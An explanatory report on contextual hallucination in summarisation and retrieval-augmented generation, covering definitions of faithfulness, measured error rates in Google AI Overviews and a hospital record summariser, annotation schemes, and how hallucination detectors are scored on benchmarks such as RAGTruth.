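# Contextual hallucination in summarisation and retrieval-augmented generation: definitions, detection methods and known failure modes

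## Summaries and answers written from sources, and how they go wrong

A contextual hallucination is a statement in a language model's output that contradicts the source text the model was given, or that the source text does not support. Language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, now write many summaries of reports and answers drawn from web pages or company files. The source text is the context, the output is the response, and the model that wrote it is the generator. Most of a typical response agrees with its context, but hallucinations read as smoothly as the rest, so a reader can find them only by checking the source.

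In summarisation, someone supplies a document and the generator writes a shorter version. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search, because the person asking has a question but no document. Suppose a visitor to Scotland asks when the Forth Bridge opened and what it carries. The system holds a collection of pages cut into short passages, and it ranks the passages by how well they match the question. One of the top two reads, "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. It carries the railway between Edinburgh and Fife." The other reads, "The Forth Road Bridge, a little way upstream, opened in 1964." The system pastes both into a prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. The generator then writes, "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and carries the railway between Edinburgh and Fife." Everything in that answer is in the first passage.

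The most widely seen product of this kind is probably Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers shown above search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) describe a custom Gemini model that works alongside Google's ranking system, writes from web pages and links to them as evidence. Google says AI Overviews reach more than two billion people.

Given only the two sentences about the railway bridge, a generator might instead write, "The Forth Bridge, a World Heritage Site, opened in 1964 and carries the railway between Edinburgh and Fife." The year contradicts the source, which gives 1890. The World Heritage claim is true, because UNESCO listed the bridge in 2015, but it is an unsupported addition because neither sentence mentions or implies it. Researchers often call a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition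 an extrinsic one. The next section sets out finer categories.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A true remark can still count as an error, because being faithful is different from being factual. A response is faithful if its context supports every claim in it, and factual if its claims agree with the world. Faithful responses are usually factual too, because most sources are mostly right, but a response that faithfully repeats a source's mistake is not factual. Imagine a leaflet with a misprint: "The Forth Bridge opened in 1980. It carries the railway between Edinburgh and Fife." Each claim in a summary of that leaflet can be faithful or unfaithful, and true or false, which gives four possible combinations.

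| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The leaflet supports it** | "The bridge carries the railway." | "The bridge opened in 1980." |
| **The leaflet does not support it** | "The bridge opened in 1890." | "The bridge opened in 1964." |

The bottom left box is counterintuitive because a generator that silently corrects the misprint has produced a contextual hallucination, while one that copies it has not. The correction is more useful to the visitor. But a lawyer who needs to know what a contract provides, or an editor checking the leaflet before it goes to print, needs a summary that reports what the document says, including its errors. Faithfulness is also practical to check, because anyone with the context can do so without establishing the facts independently.

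There is some evidence that the two properties also vary independently in real use. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September 2026. They graded the resulting overviews against the pages cited, and separately against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The rank correlation between grounding and medical quality (accuracy and completeness together) was 0.01, so better-grounded overviews were hardly any better medically. Among the shorter questions, the correlation was 0.06. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Both gradings relied on automated graders, and noise in two measures pulls any correlation between them towards zero, so a modest link could still exist.

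### Answering from memory

Closed-book tests measure what a model states when it has no source. Much of what people read about hallucination rates concerns this rather than errors in using a source. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a closed-book test for the testing firm Artificial Analysis from 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

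The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, 12 wrong and 3 partly right, and declines the other 15, has a rate of 12/30, or 40%, although it got only 12% of the questions wrong. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. It does not measure how many claims in a summary lack support, so the two kinds of percentage are not comparable.

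The hallucination rate also does not follow from how much a model knows, since a model that knows little can still decline to guess. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra next. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates are two of Google's Gemini 4 models, at 4%, and the very small LFM3-1.7B, at 8%.

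A model that rarely guesses from memory does not necessarily stick to a document it is given, and some tests measure the two separately. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Google's FACTS benchmark has one component for answering from a supplied document and another for closed-book questions.

### Why a supplied source does not prevent the error

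Including the right answer in the prompt reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it, because a generator has no separate mode for copying from a source. Each word it writes depends on both the prompt and what the model learned in training. An instruction to use only the passages gives the prompt more influence but does not remove the influence of training.

The World Heritage remark comes from the model's training data, where the bridge appears many times, often next to that phrase. Something similar may explain an error that Xu and colleagues found in an overview about Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission. The overview described the spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the craft would loop around without going into orbit. Nobody outside Google can trace how that sentence was produced, but the model may have used "orbit" because it is the usual word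 for such a trip.

A generator can also attach a detail from one passage to the subject of another. In the RAG example, the prompt gave a year for each bridge, so a generator that attaches 1964 to the railway bridge makes a wrong claim using only material from its context. In a milder case from Xu and colleagues, an overview gave about 10:30 in the evening as the end time of the 2026 Oscars. The cited pages gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, along with a typical running time of three and a half hours. The study's checker accepted the claim as loosely supported, which is defensible, though a stricter checker might have rejected it.

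Gaps in the sources also cause errors. A user asks for something the passages do not contain, and the generator supplies it anyway because the prompt calls for an answer. An overview on the Coachella festival named AXS as a ticket seller when the cited pages mentioned only other sellers, such as the official site and StubHub. In the health study, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview told her to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. The added material usually comes from training, so this cause overlaps with the influence of memory.

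Another possibility is that the passages had little influence on the answers. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer health questions mostly from what it learned in training, or that the system may write the answer first and then look for matching citations. Either would explain why grounding and accuracy were unrelated. Their data cannot show whether either is true, because that would require comparing the same model with and without retrieval. Some detectors use the generator's internal state to try to measure how much it relied on its context as it wrote.

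### How common the error is

The largest count so far is the AI Overviews study by Xu and colleagues. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches through Google from a single location in the United States, 7,583 of which produced an overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into single factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% failed. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

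The failed claims were unevenly spread across the overviews. About 42% had none, while in 2.7% more than half the claims failed.

The reliability of the 11% figure depends mostly on which source text the checker had. The checker matched human annotators on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, and was too lenient on the other two. But the researchers did not collect text from social media or video pages, which many overviews cite. If missing pages supported every failed claim in those overviews, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. In weather searches, forecast pages had changed before the crawler reached them, so the checker marked correct temperatures as errors. The step that split overviews into claims also missed roughly one fact in six, and errors among those facts would not have been counted. Half of the searches were about sports. For everyday queries about current events, a fair estimate is that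 between one claim in twenty and one in nine is unsupported.

Results look much worse for long medical questions. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an openly available model trained to check statements against documents, and found support for only 47.1% of the statements that had a citation it could check. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders judged more to be supported than HallOumi did, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

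These two results are hard to reconcile. In the trending-search study, health was the best category, with support for 94.8% of claims, although that figure rests on just 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions and the different checker explain the gap. The questions cannot explain much of it, because within their own data support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex, before correction, and restricting the analysis to short questions did not change the main conclusions. The checking rule looks like a better explanation. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page an overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues required it from the pages attached to the particular statement. A claim supported only by a page cited elsewhere in the overview would therefore count as supported only under Xu and colleagues' rule.

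Hospitals have begun to use similar tools on patient records, where the context is long and a wrong detail can do harm. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summariser built into electronic health records, across a seven-hospital system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they collected 706 summaries and built an automated detector that broke them into small units of content. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, validated it on 5 and ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units.

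This figure is close to Google's only by coincidence, since the two come from different tasks and different checkers. The validation was also limited. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units, all from five summaries, which leaves about nine disagreements. An error rate of 3% matters when only 12% of units are flagged, and if most of the errors were false alarms, the true figure could be a good deal lower. Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated, but an automated flag cannot establish that.

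The same evaluation found that, on average, the tool drew on 5.8% of the available notes. Omitting so much is a serious defect, but it is separate from unfaithfulness. A summary is faithful if the record supports what it includes, even if it leaves out nearly everything else.

### What a detector takes in and gives back

Checking 98,000 claims by hand, or even 40,000, is impractical, so all three studies depended on a detector. Whatever its method, a detector takes the context, the user's request and the response, and estimates which parts of the response the context does not support.

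The request can affect both what an answer claims and what counts as a fault. "In 1890" makes a claim only when read with its question, and the World Heritage remark would have been welcome if the visitor had asked for background from general knowledge. Some detectors work without the request by rewriting each claim to stand on its own, with full names in place of pronouns, as Xu and colleagues did.

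Detectors report their results in different forms. The simplest is a score, either for the whole response or for each statement in it. HallOumi labels each statement supported or unsupported and gives a confidence. Other detectors mark spans, which are specific stretches of text. In the faulty answer about the bridge, these would be "a World Heritage Site" and "1964". Others explain the error in writing, for instance that the source gives 1890 as the opening year and does not mention heritage status. A detector can also combine these forms. The checker in the AI Overviews study returned a label and a confidence for every claim, plus the matching pages and the passage it had relied on. A score is enough for a system that blocks bad responses automatically, but an editor who has to repair a summary needs to know which words to look at.

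## Which claims count as unsupported

Whether a detector is right to flag a claim depends on what counts as support. Everyone would call the wrong opening year for the Forth Bridge an error, but researchers disagree about the World Heritage remark. Some call it an error, some accept it because it is true, and others give it a separate label. Reported error rates and detector scores change with these choices.

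### The main definitions

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined a hallucination in a summary as any span of text that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the document, and extrinsic ones add material that is not in it. In one example, a BBC article reported that the Conservatives had picked Zac Goldsmith to run for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error because it combined words from the article into a false description. Another summary called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is an extrinsic error because that name is not in the article.

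This rule sorts errors by where the material came from. Later authors often sort them by how the claim relates to the source. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, for example, define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source. The two rules usually agree, but they classify the Khan example differently. Nothing in the article rules out an earlier term as mayor, so under the second rule the phrase is an unsupported addition. Counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

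Alansari and Luqman also describe a wider use of "faithfulness hallucination" that includes ignoring an instruction, such as answering in English when the user asked for an Arabic translation. Such an answer is faulty, but all its claims may still be supported.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined support instead of error in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s*, read as of a time *t*, is "attributable to identified sources" if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source, with a chosen level of confidence. Users of the definition set that level, so they can make it as strict as they like.

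The test applies to complete statements, so annotators have to read a short answer such as "in 1890" together with its question. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether a response was clear before showing them the source, because people who can see the source tend to use it to work out what a vague response means. The annotators also had to ignore whether the source was correct. The test does not cover questions and commands, since they contain no claims.

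Attribution gives a single verdict and does not separate contradictions from additions. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, a collection of RAG responses with errors marked by hand, separate the two and divide each by how plain the error is:

- **Evident conflict** is a direct contradiction that is easy to verify, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name.
- **Subtle conflict** changes the meaning through a word with different implications or severity, for instance "condemned" where the source has "criticised".
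- **Evident baseless information** is a detail with nothing behind it in the source.
- **Subtle baseless information** goes beyond the source with inferred details, opinions or general assumptions, such as a remark that a restaurant is popular with families.

A hurried reader could easily miss a conflict annotated as "evident". In one example, a passage gave 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the time for good 3D ultrasound pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones, but the response gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. The conflict is clear once the two sentences are side by side. Baseless information was much more common than conflict in the responses that Niu and colleagues collected.

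FaithBench, a summarisation benchmark that Bao and colleagues published in 2025, adds two classes for cases that a yes-or-no label handles badly. Benign content clearly lacks support in the source, but common sense or general knowledge backs it and a reader would accept or even welcome it. Content is questionable if reasonable people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination. Everything else that lacks support is "unwanted", which FaithBench divides into intrinsic and extrinsic.

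Each scheme classifies the World Heritage remark differently. It fails the attribution test. In RAGTruth it is evident baseless information, with an extra tag for content that may be true. Its closest class in FaithBench is benign. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) labels the names and other entities in a summary, and has a category of factual hallucination for additions like this one. A detector that flags the remark would be marked correct under some of these schemes and could be marked wrong under another.

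### Borderline cases

On the strict reading, a true fact that the source lacks is unsupported, so the World Heritage remark is an error. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for being strict. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, the answer should come from the policy document, because terms differ between plans and change over time. The generator may have learned last year's terms. Niu and colleagues add that models are relatively likely to get detailed facts wrong when they supply them from memory.

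Maynez and colleagues take the lenient side and accept an addition if it is true and improves the summary. Human writers often make such additions. In the same study, annotators found unsupported content in 77% of the opening sentences that BBC journalists had written for their own articles. Rashkin and colleagues examined reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail and found that only 54% of those clear enough to judge passed the attribution test. One failed because it said that Blackpool were bottom of their league, a fact that many readers of the sports pages would have known but that the article did not mention.

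Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not in the source, were false. Exempting true additions would therefore have excused few machine errors at the time. Today's models contain far more factual knowledge, so the share of additions that are true has probably risen, and the choice between counting and exempting them now matters more. RAGTruth marks true additions separately, so each user can make that choice later.

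Most researchers accept in principle that a claim is supported if it can be deduced or calculated from the source. For example, if the source says that the railway bridge opened in 1890 and the road bridge in 1964, a reader can work out that the road bridge opened 74 years later. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a RAG benchmark called TRIVIA+, whose annotation guidelines allow annotators to derive a number mathematically and to draw conclusions from what the article provides.

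A sum is harder to judge when it depends on a premise that the source leaves out. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that gives the running times of three films, *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201). A response says the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The addition is correct, but the source doesn't state that these three films make up the trilogy, and it specifies the theatrical edition only for the first. A strict annotator could reject the total because of either omission, while a lenient one would assume the missing facts and accept it.

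Checking dates can require the same kind of reasoning. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a response gives a Bank of America share price for 8 August 2024, but the source, timestamped 1 August, gives that price for "today". Under the guidelines, this is a contradiction, but an annotator who overlooked the timestamp would mark the claim as supported because the prices match.

Some models make unsupported inferences from missing information. The business records that Niu and colleagues used had some empty fields, which some models read as "no". If the outdoor seating field was blank, for example, a model might claim that the restaurant had none. Niu and colleagues count such claims as baseless but tag them, so that anyone whose data uses blanks to mean "no" can choose to accept them.

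**Common knowledge.** Understanding any source takes some background knowledge. For example, a reader has to know what logistics means to see that a company which picks, packs and ships products handles it. Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not rely on outside knowledge of specific people, dates or events. If an article mentions a Pixar executive only as "Docter", a response that gives Pete Docter's job title counts as unsupported, though a lenient reader would accept the title as a courtesy to the audience. Maynez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them. They classify "President Obama" as an intrinsic hallucination, although a journalist would write it without hesitation.

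Names cause the same kind of dispute. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, the passage described the charity of someone it mostly called "Mayer", and the response was about John Mayer's charity. Ordinary annotators accepted the response, but the experts, two of the paper's authors, rejected it because the passage might concern another Mayer. Their rejection seems too strict, since the passage later mentions an auction of John Mayer items.

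**A paraphrase can remove a hedge.** Suppose an engineers' report says that repairs may delay trains, and the summary says they will. This fails the attribution test because the engineers did not say that delays were certain. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject a response that changed even slight details. A more lenient view is that summaries have to compress, and "will" is unlikely to mislead readers much if the rest of the report makes delays look almost certain. That argument is weak for medical or legal text, where the hedge may be the most important word.

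It is also unclear what type of error changing "may" to "will" is. "Will" does not contradict "may", so logically it is an unsupported addition, but it changes the force of the original, which also fits RAGTruth's subtle conflict. Yu and colleagues' detector splits responses into separate claims before checking them, and they have it keep negations, quantities and words such as "may" because removing a hedge changes the claim.

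Claims that are more precise than their source raise the same problem. Rashkin and colleagues rejected "late 1904" as the opening date of the New York subway when the source gave only the year. The subway opened in October 1904, so anyone who accepts true additions would accept this one.

A summary can make an unsupported claim by wrongly joining two facts from the source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about Apollo 11, which launched on 16 July 1969 and landed four days later. According to the summary, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin took part in the mission and landed on the Moon on 16 July, but the source gives that date for the launch. A generous reader might apply the date only to "took part", since the mission began that day. The same summary's claim that both men were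 39 is wrong on any reading, because the passage gives Armstrong's age as 38.

Some vague evaluative words are clearly unsupported, but others are hard to judge because the source contains facts that might justify them. In their guidelines, Rashkin and colleagues reject a response's description of Louis XIV as "a very good person" because it is an opinion and the source describes only his work on Versailles. Peisakhovsky and colleagues considered a summary that called an accident "serious" when the source said the injured needed hospital treatment. On a strict reading, the word is an addition because the source never rates the accident, but a lenient reader would accept it because an accident that puts people in hospital is serious by any normal standard. The researchers could not decide between the two readings and dropped the example.

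### Why an omission is a different fault

Leaving something out does not in itself make a response unfaithful. A checker can find unsupported claims by looking for each of the response's claims in the source, but finding omissions means going through the source and judging which parts the response should have included, given its length, purpose and reader. Maynez and colleagues warn that a measure of support on its own is easy to game, because a summary that only copies the document's first sentence would always pass.

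An omission makes a claim unsupported only when it changes the meaning of what remains. If a notice states that a bridge will close on Sunday if winds are high, a summary stating that it will close on Sunday is unsupported because it drops the condition. Rashkin and colleagues count a response as unattributable when it misrepresents the source by leaving out important context. The practical rule is to check the claim as written. If the source supports it, any other missing detail is a matter of coverage. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models often reported missing details as errors, even when instructed to check only what the summary contained.

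### The unit in which to record an error

Researchers also differ in how much text each verdict covers. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compare several lengths of text using one invented news item, adapted here. In the source, Philips came under investigation after selling more than 250,000 units on Amazon. After a month, the police let it carry on without restrictions. The summary reads, "After record sales, Amazon faced a month-long investigation, and the police ordered it to stop trading." It has three errors: the source does not mention a record, the company investigated was Philips, and the police let it continue.

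| Unit | What an annotator records | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Unfaithful | How many errors there are, where they are and what they are |
| Sentence | Unfaithful | The same, because the summary is one sentence long |
| Entity | "Amazon" | The record and the police order, since neither is a name |
| Span | "record", "Amazon", "ordered it to stop trading" | What is wrong with each phrase, and any fixed rule for where it begins and ends |
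| Atomic fact | Amazon had record sales: no. Amazon faced an investigation: no. The investigation lasted a month: yes. The police ordered Amazon to stop trading: no. | Which part of each fact is wrong, and the true number of errors |
| Question and answer | Who faced an investigation? Amazon: no. How long did it last? A month: yes. What did the police do to Amazon? Ordered it to stop trading: no. | The record, unless someone asks about it, and any error inside a question |
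| Free description | The source does not call the sales a record. The company was Philips. The police allowed it to continue. | Easy comparison between one annotator's list and another's |

Atomic facts, which are short statements that each express one thing, distort the error count. The wrong company appears in all three failed facts. Replacing "Amazon" with "Philips" would correct one error but make only one fact pass, because the other two each contain a second error. The same duplication affects any score based on the share of facts that pass. Splitting can also hide an error. If the Apollo summary is split into "the mission took place in July 1969" and "the astronauts landed on the Moon", both facts pass and the wrong landing date is lost. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries partly because supported pieces can combine into something the source does not support,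 for instance when events appear in the wrong order or a pronoun refers to the wrong person.

The span is the most convenient unit for an editor, but its boundaries are partly arbitrary. An annotator could reasonably mark either "record" or "record sales", and a score that counts overlapping characters penalises one of them. The third span is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the police gave no such order or that someone other than the police gave it. For errors like this, Peisakhovsky and colleagues prefer free descriptions, which can describe any error, though two descriptions of the same error may share hardly any words. They used GPT-4o to match a detector's descriptions with the human ones, and its matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 against those of human annotators.

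The coarsest unit to label is the whole response, and one unsupported sentence is enough to make it unfaithful. Chen and colleagues have annotators label each sentence, then give the response the strictest label that any sentence received. In their example, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg counts as unfaithful because one sentence adds a casualty figure of over 50,000 that the source lacks, even though the source fully supports the other two.

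The reported failure rate can change greatly depending on whether it counts claims or whole responses. In the study of Google's AI Overviews, 11% of claims failed, but 58% of overviews in the same data contained at least one failed claim.

### How far trained annotators agree

Most studies report agreement with a coefficient that corrects for chance. The usual form is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

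so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. When two annotators in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' study judged whether suggested errors were real, they agreed 87.7% of the time. Chance would have produced about 54%, which gives a kappa of 0.73.

| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Each word of a one-sentence summary | Kappa 0.67 to 0.73 |
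| Rashkin and colleagues | Whether the source supports a whole response | Alpha, a similar coefficient, 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Peisakhovsky and colleagues | Whether a suggested error is real | Kappa 0.73 |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers drawn from often long documents | Kappa 0.46 |
| Niu and colleagues | Whole responses, and spans within them | 91.8% and 78.8%, not corrected for chance |

Niu and colleagues' agreement figure for whole responses is better than it may look. About 43% of their responses contained an error, and two people each flagging 43% of responses at random would agree on only 51% of all responses. Lower agreement on spans is unsurprising, since two annotators can notice the same error and mark different words.

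One explanation for the remaining disagreement is that people miss things. Long sources are tiring to check, and agreement was lowest for Chen and colleagues' sources, which averaged 9,300 characters and ran to 94,000. Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators in that study were right about 77% of the time, and Chen and colleagues removed several poor performers partway through. Training can help. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, an auditor approved 67% of the sampled summary judgements from the first batch, 87% from the second, 94% from the third and all from the fourth onwards. Heavy rewording also makes errors harder to spot. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found in *FEQA* that people agreed less about summaries that departed further from the document's wording.

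Reviewing annotated responses again also uncovers many errors. Yu and colleagues report that their own review of 2,675 responses increased the number of hallucination cases by a factor of 1.68, and that when two annotators independently rechecked 408 RAGTruth responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Disagreements over wording alone cannot explain a tenfold rise, but some of it may come from new annotators applying a stricter rule or dividing one error into several spans, rather than from errors missed the first time.

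The other explanation is that some cases have no right answer. Most of the disagreements that Rashkin and colleagues examined between experts and ordinary annotators involved a vague source or response. The experts tended to be harsher, which suggests that the groups applied different standards more than it suggests inattention. The two groups agreed no better than chance on whether a news summary was clear enough to check. Rashkin and colleagues compare the task to the work of journalists and judges, who can read the same text carefully and legitimately disagree.

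Peisakhovsky and colleagues offer the best way to weigh the two explanations, because they showed people possible errors and asked them to judge each one. A person who has overlooked an error should recognise it once someone points it out, whereas an ambiguous case should stay doubtful. They had GPT-4o suggest as many errors as it could in summaries that others had already annotated, then reviewed the suggestions themselves. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of 500 summaries labelled clean turned out to have at least one. They also dropped 181 of 1,586 examples (11%) because they could not decide. In one of these, the summary said the astronaut Chris Hadfield was leaving the International Space Station, while the source said only that it was time for him to leave.

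Oversight therefore seems to be the larger problem, at least in that dataset, though the figure for undecidable cases is rough because usually only one person reviewed each example. More annotators and more time will catch a wrong date, but they will not settle whether an accident was "serious", and a majority vote on that word only records which reading was more popular. Rashkin and colleagues' experts could mark such cases as "either option acceptable", and FaithBench's "questionable" class serves the same purpose.

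## How detectors are tested

To test a detector, researchers run it on labelled responses and count how often its flags match the labels. A high score can come from a good detector, from errors that are easy to detect, or from labels that repeat the detector's own mistakes.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged material that really is unsupported. Recall is the share of unsupported material that the detector flags. Either is easy to raise on its own. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the most blatant errors will usually have high precision. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are:

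F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Answer-level F1 counts whole responses, each either faulty or clean, while span-F1 counts characters. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, define span-F1 by comparing the character positions that annotators marked with those that the detector flagged. Suppose annotators mark 40 characters of a response as unsupported, and a detector flags 60 characters, including 30 of those 40. Precision is then 30/60 = 0.50, recall is 30/40 = 0.75 and span-F1 is 0.60.

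Some researchers report intersection over union (IoU) instead, which divides the overlap by all the characters that either side marked. Here that is 30/70, or 0.43. For a single response, IoU converts exactly to span-F1 through the formula F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). But IoU is lower than span-F1 unless the match is perfect or there is no overlap, so an IoU from one paper is not comparable with a span-F1 from another.

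Counting characters gives long errors more weight than short ones. In the faulty answer about the Forth Bridge, "a World Heritage Site" has 21 characters and "1964" has four. A detector that flags only the first phrase gets a span-F1 of 0.91, even though it misses the wrong date, which is the worse error. A detector that flags the whole 107-character sentence catches both errors but scores 0.38.

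Yu and colleagues add up the characters over the whole test set before they calculate the score, so one long error can outweigh several short ones. Pooling also avoids dividing zero by zero when the detector correctly flags nothing in a clean response. Such a response has no effect on the pooled score, but any false flag on a clean response lowers precision.

Answer-level scores are usually much higher than span scores, because a flag anywhere in a faulty response counts as correct, even if it marks the wrong phrase. In Dong and colleagues' comparison on RAGTruth, the larger version of LettuceDetect, a small model trained to label individual words, had an F1 of 79% at the answer level and 59% at the span level.

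**AUROC.** Many detectors give each response a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a response is flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate faulty responses from clean ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty response scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two faulty responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the faulty response scores higher in three of the four faulty-clean pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

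Anyone who deploys a detector still has to choose a threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that any threshold will suit their purpose. The choice of threshold can also inflate a published F1. For two of their detectors, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test set, which they acknowledge may make the results optimistic.

### The effect of prevalence

A detector's F1 depends on prevalence, the share of responses that are faulty. Consider­ed here is a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, so it flags 80% of faulty responses and 10% of clean ones. If 350 of 1,000 responses are faulty, it flags 280 of those and 65 of the 650 clean ones, so 81% of its flags are right. If only 30 are faulty, it flags 24 of those and 97 of the 970 clean ones, so only 20% of its flags are right. F1 falls from 0.81 to 0.32, even though the detector's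 recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC are the same in both cases.

Differences this large occur in practice. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues' annotators found errors in 52% of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers to questions, but in only 5% of GPT-4's. A detector that has high precision on a weak generator's answers may therefore produce mostly false alarms on a strong one's. Longer responses raise prevalence again because each has more chances to contain an error.

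How good an F1 score is also depends on prevalence. A detector that flags every response has perfect recall, and its precision equals the prevalence *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). That is 0.52 when 35% of responses are faulty and 0.67 when half are. In RAGTruth's data-to-text task, where models describe a business from its Yelp record, 69% of responses were faulty, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 0.81. Niu and colleagues' GPT-4-turbo judge scored 0.78 on the responses it assessed from that task, with a recall of 100%, which is little evidence that it could tell good descriptions from bad ones.

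### RAGTruth and the errors its annotators missed

The errors in RAGTruth are organic, meaning that models made them without being asked to. Niu and colleagues gave six models from 2023 the same 2,965 prompts, which covered news articles to summarise, the Yelp records, and everyday questions with three retrieved passages each. Two people marked spans in each of the 17,790 responses, and a third reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. *CORTEX* (June 2026) still described RAGTruth as the only public RAG dataset with human labels fine enough to test detectors word by word.

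RAGTruth is dated, and its contexts are short by current standards, averaging about 1,300 characters for the questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also warns that incidental features of the dataset may correlate with its labels. The generator's style is a plausible example, because annotators found errors in 66% of Mistral-7B's responses and 14% of GPT-4's. A trained detector could therefore beat chance by recognising which model wrote a text.

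Some of the labels are wrong. *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2024), a paper that promotes its own method, gives an example in which annotators rejected a correct paraphrase. The source dated something from the late 1700s to the early 1900s, and the response put it between the late 18th and early 20th centuries.

Missed errors are a much bigger problem. The tenfold rise in marked spans mentioned earlier came from RAGTruth++, a second annotation of 408 answers and summaries. Yu and colleagues then revised nearly the whole test set, including the business descriptions, to make RAGTruth-Enhance. They used a language model to check each response and compared the result with the original label. The result and the label differed for 1,546 responses (58%), which two of the researchers then reviewed independently. The reviewers found at least one error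 in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none.

The reviewers added 3,540 spans. About 39% were generalisations that went beyond the source, 25% were numerical or logical errors, and 18% were inferences stated as fact. Many are easy to overlook. One article said that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, and the response changed this to 100 passengers and five crew. Another source named a plaintiff "Joe Doe" and the model wrote "John Doe", probably because that is the usual placeholder name.

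The two versions of LettuceDetect had span-F1 scores of 55% and 59% on the original labels, but with the new labels, Yu and colleagues measured 42% on RAGTruth-Enhance and 24% on RAGTruth++. These scores were lower because of poor recall, as the detector found only 29% and 14% of the unsupported characters, respectively. Its precision on RAGTruth++ was 91%, compared with 59% to 65% on the original labels, which suggests that many of its supposed false alarms were real errors that the first annotators had missed. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original training labels, so it probably also learned to miss the same kinds of error as those annotators.

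RAGTruth-Enhance is also biased towards errors that a language model can find. Apart from a spot check of 70 responses, people reviewed only the responses where the language model disagreed with the original label, so errors that both the model and the original annotators missed are still unmarked. This bias may help detectors built on language models, including Yu and colleagues' own.

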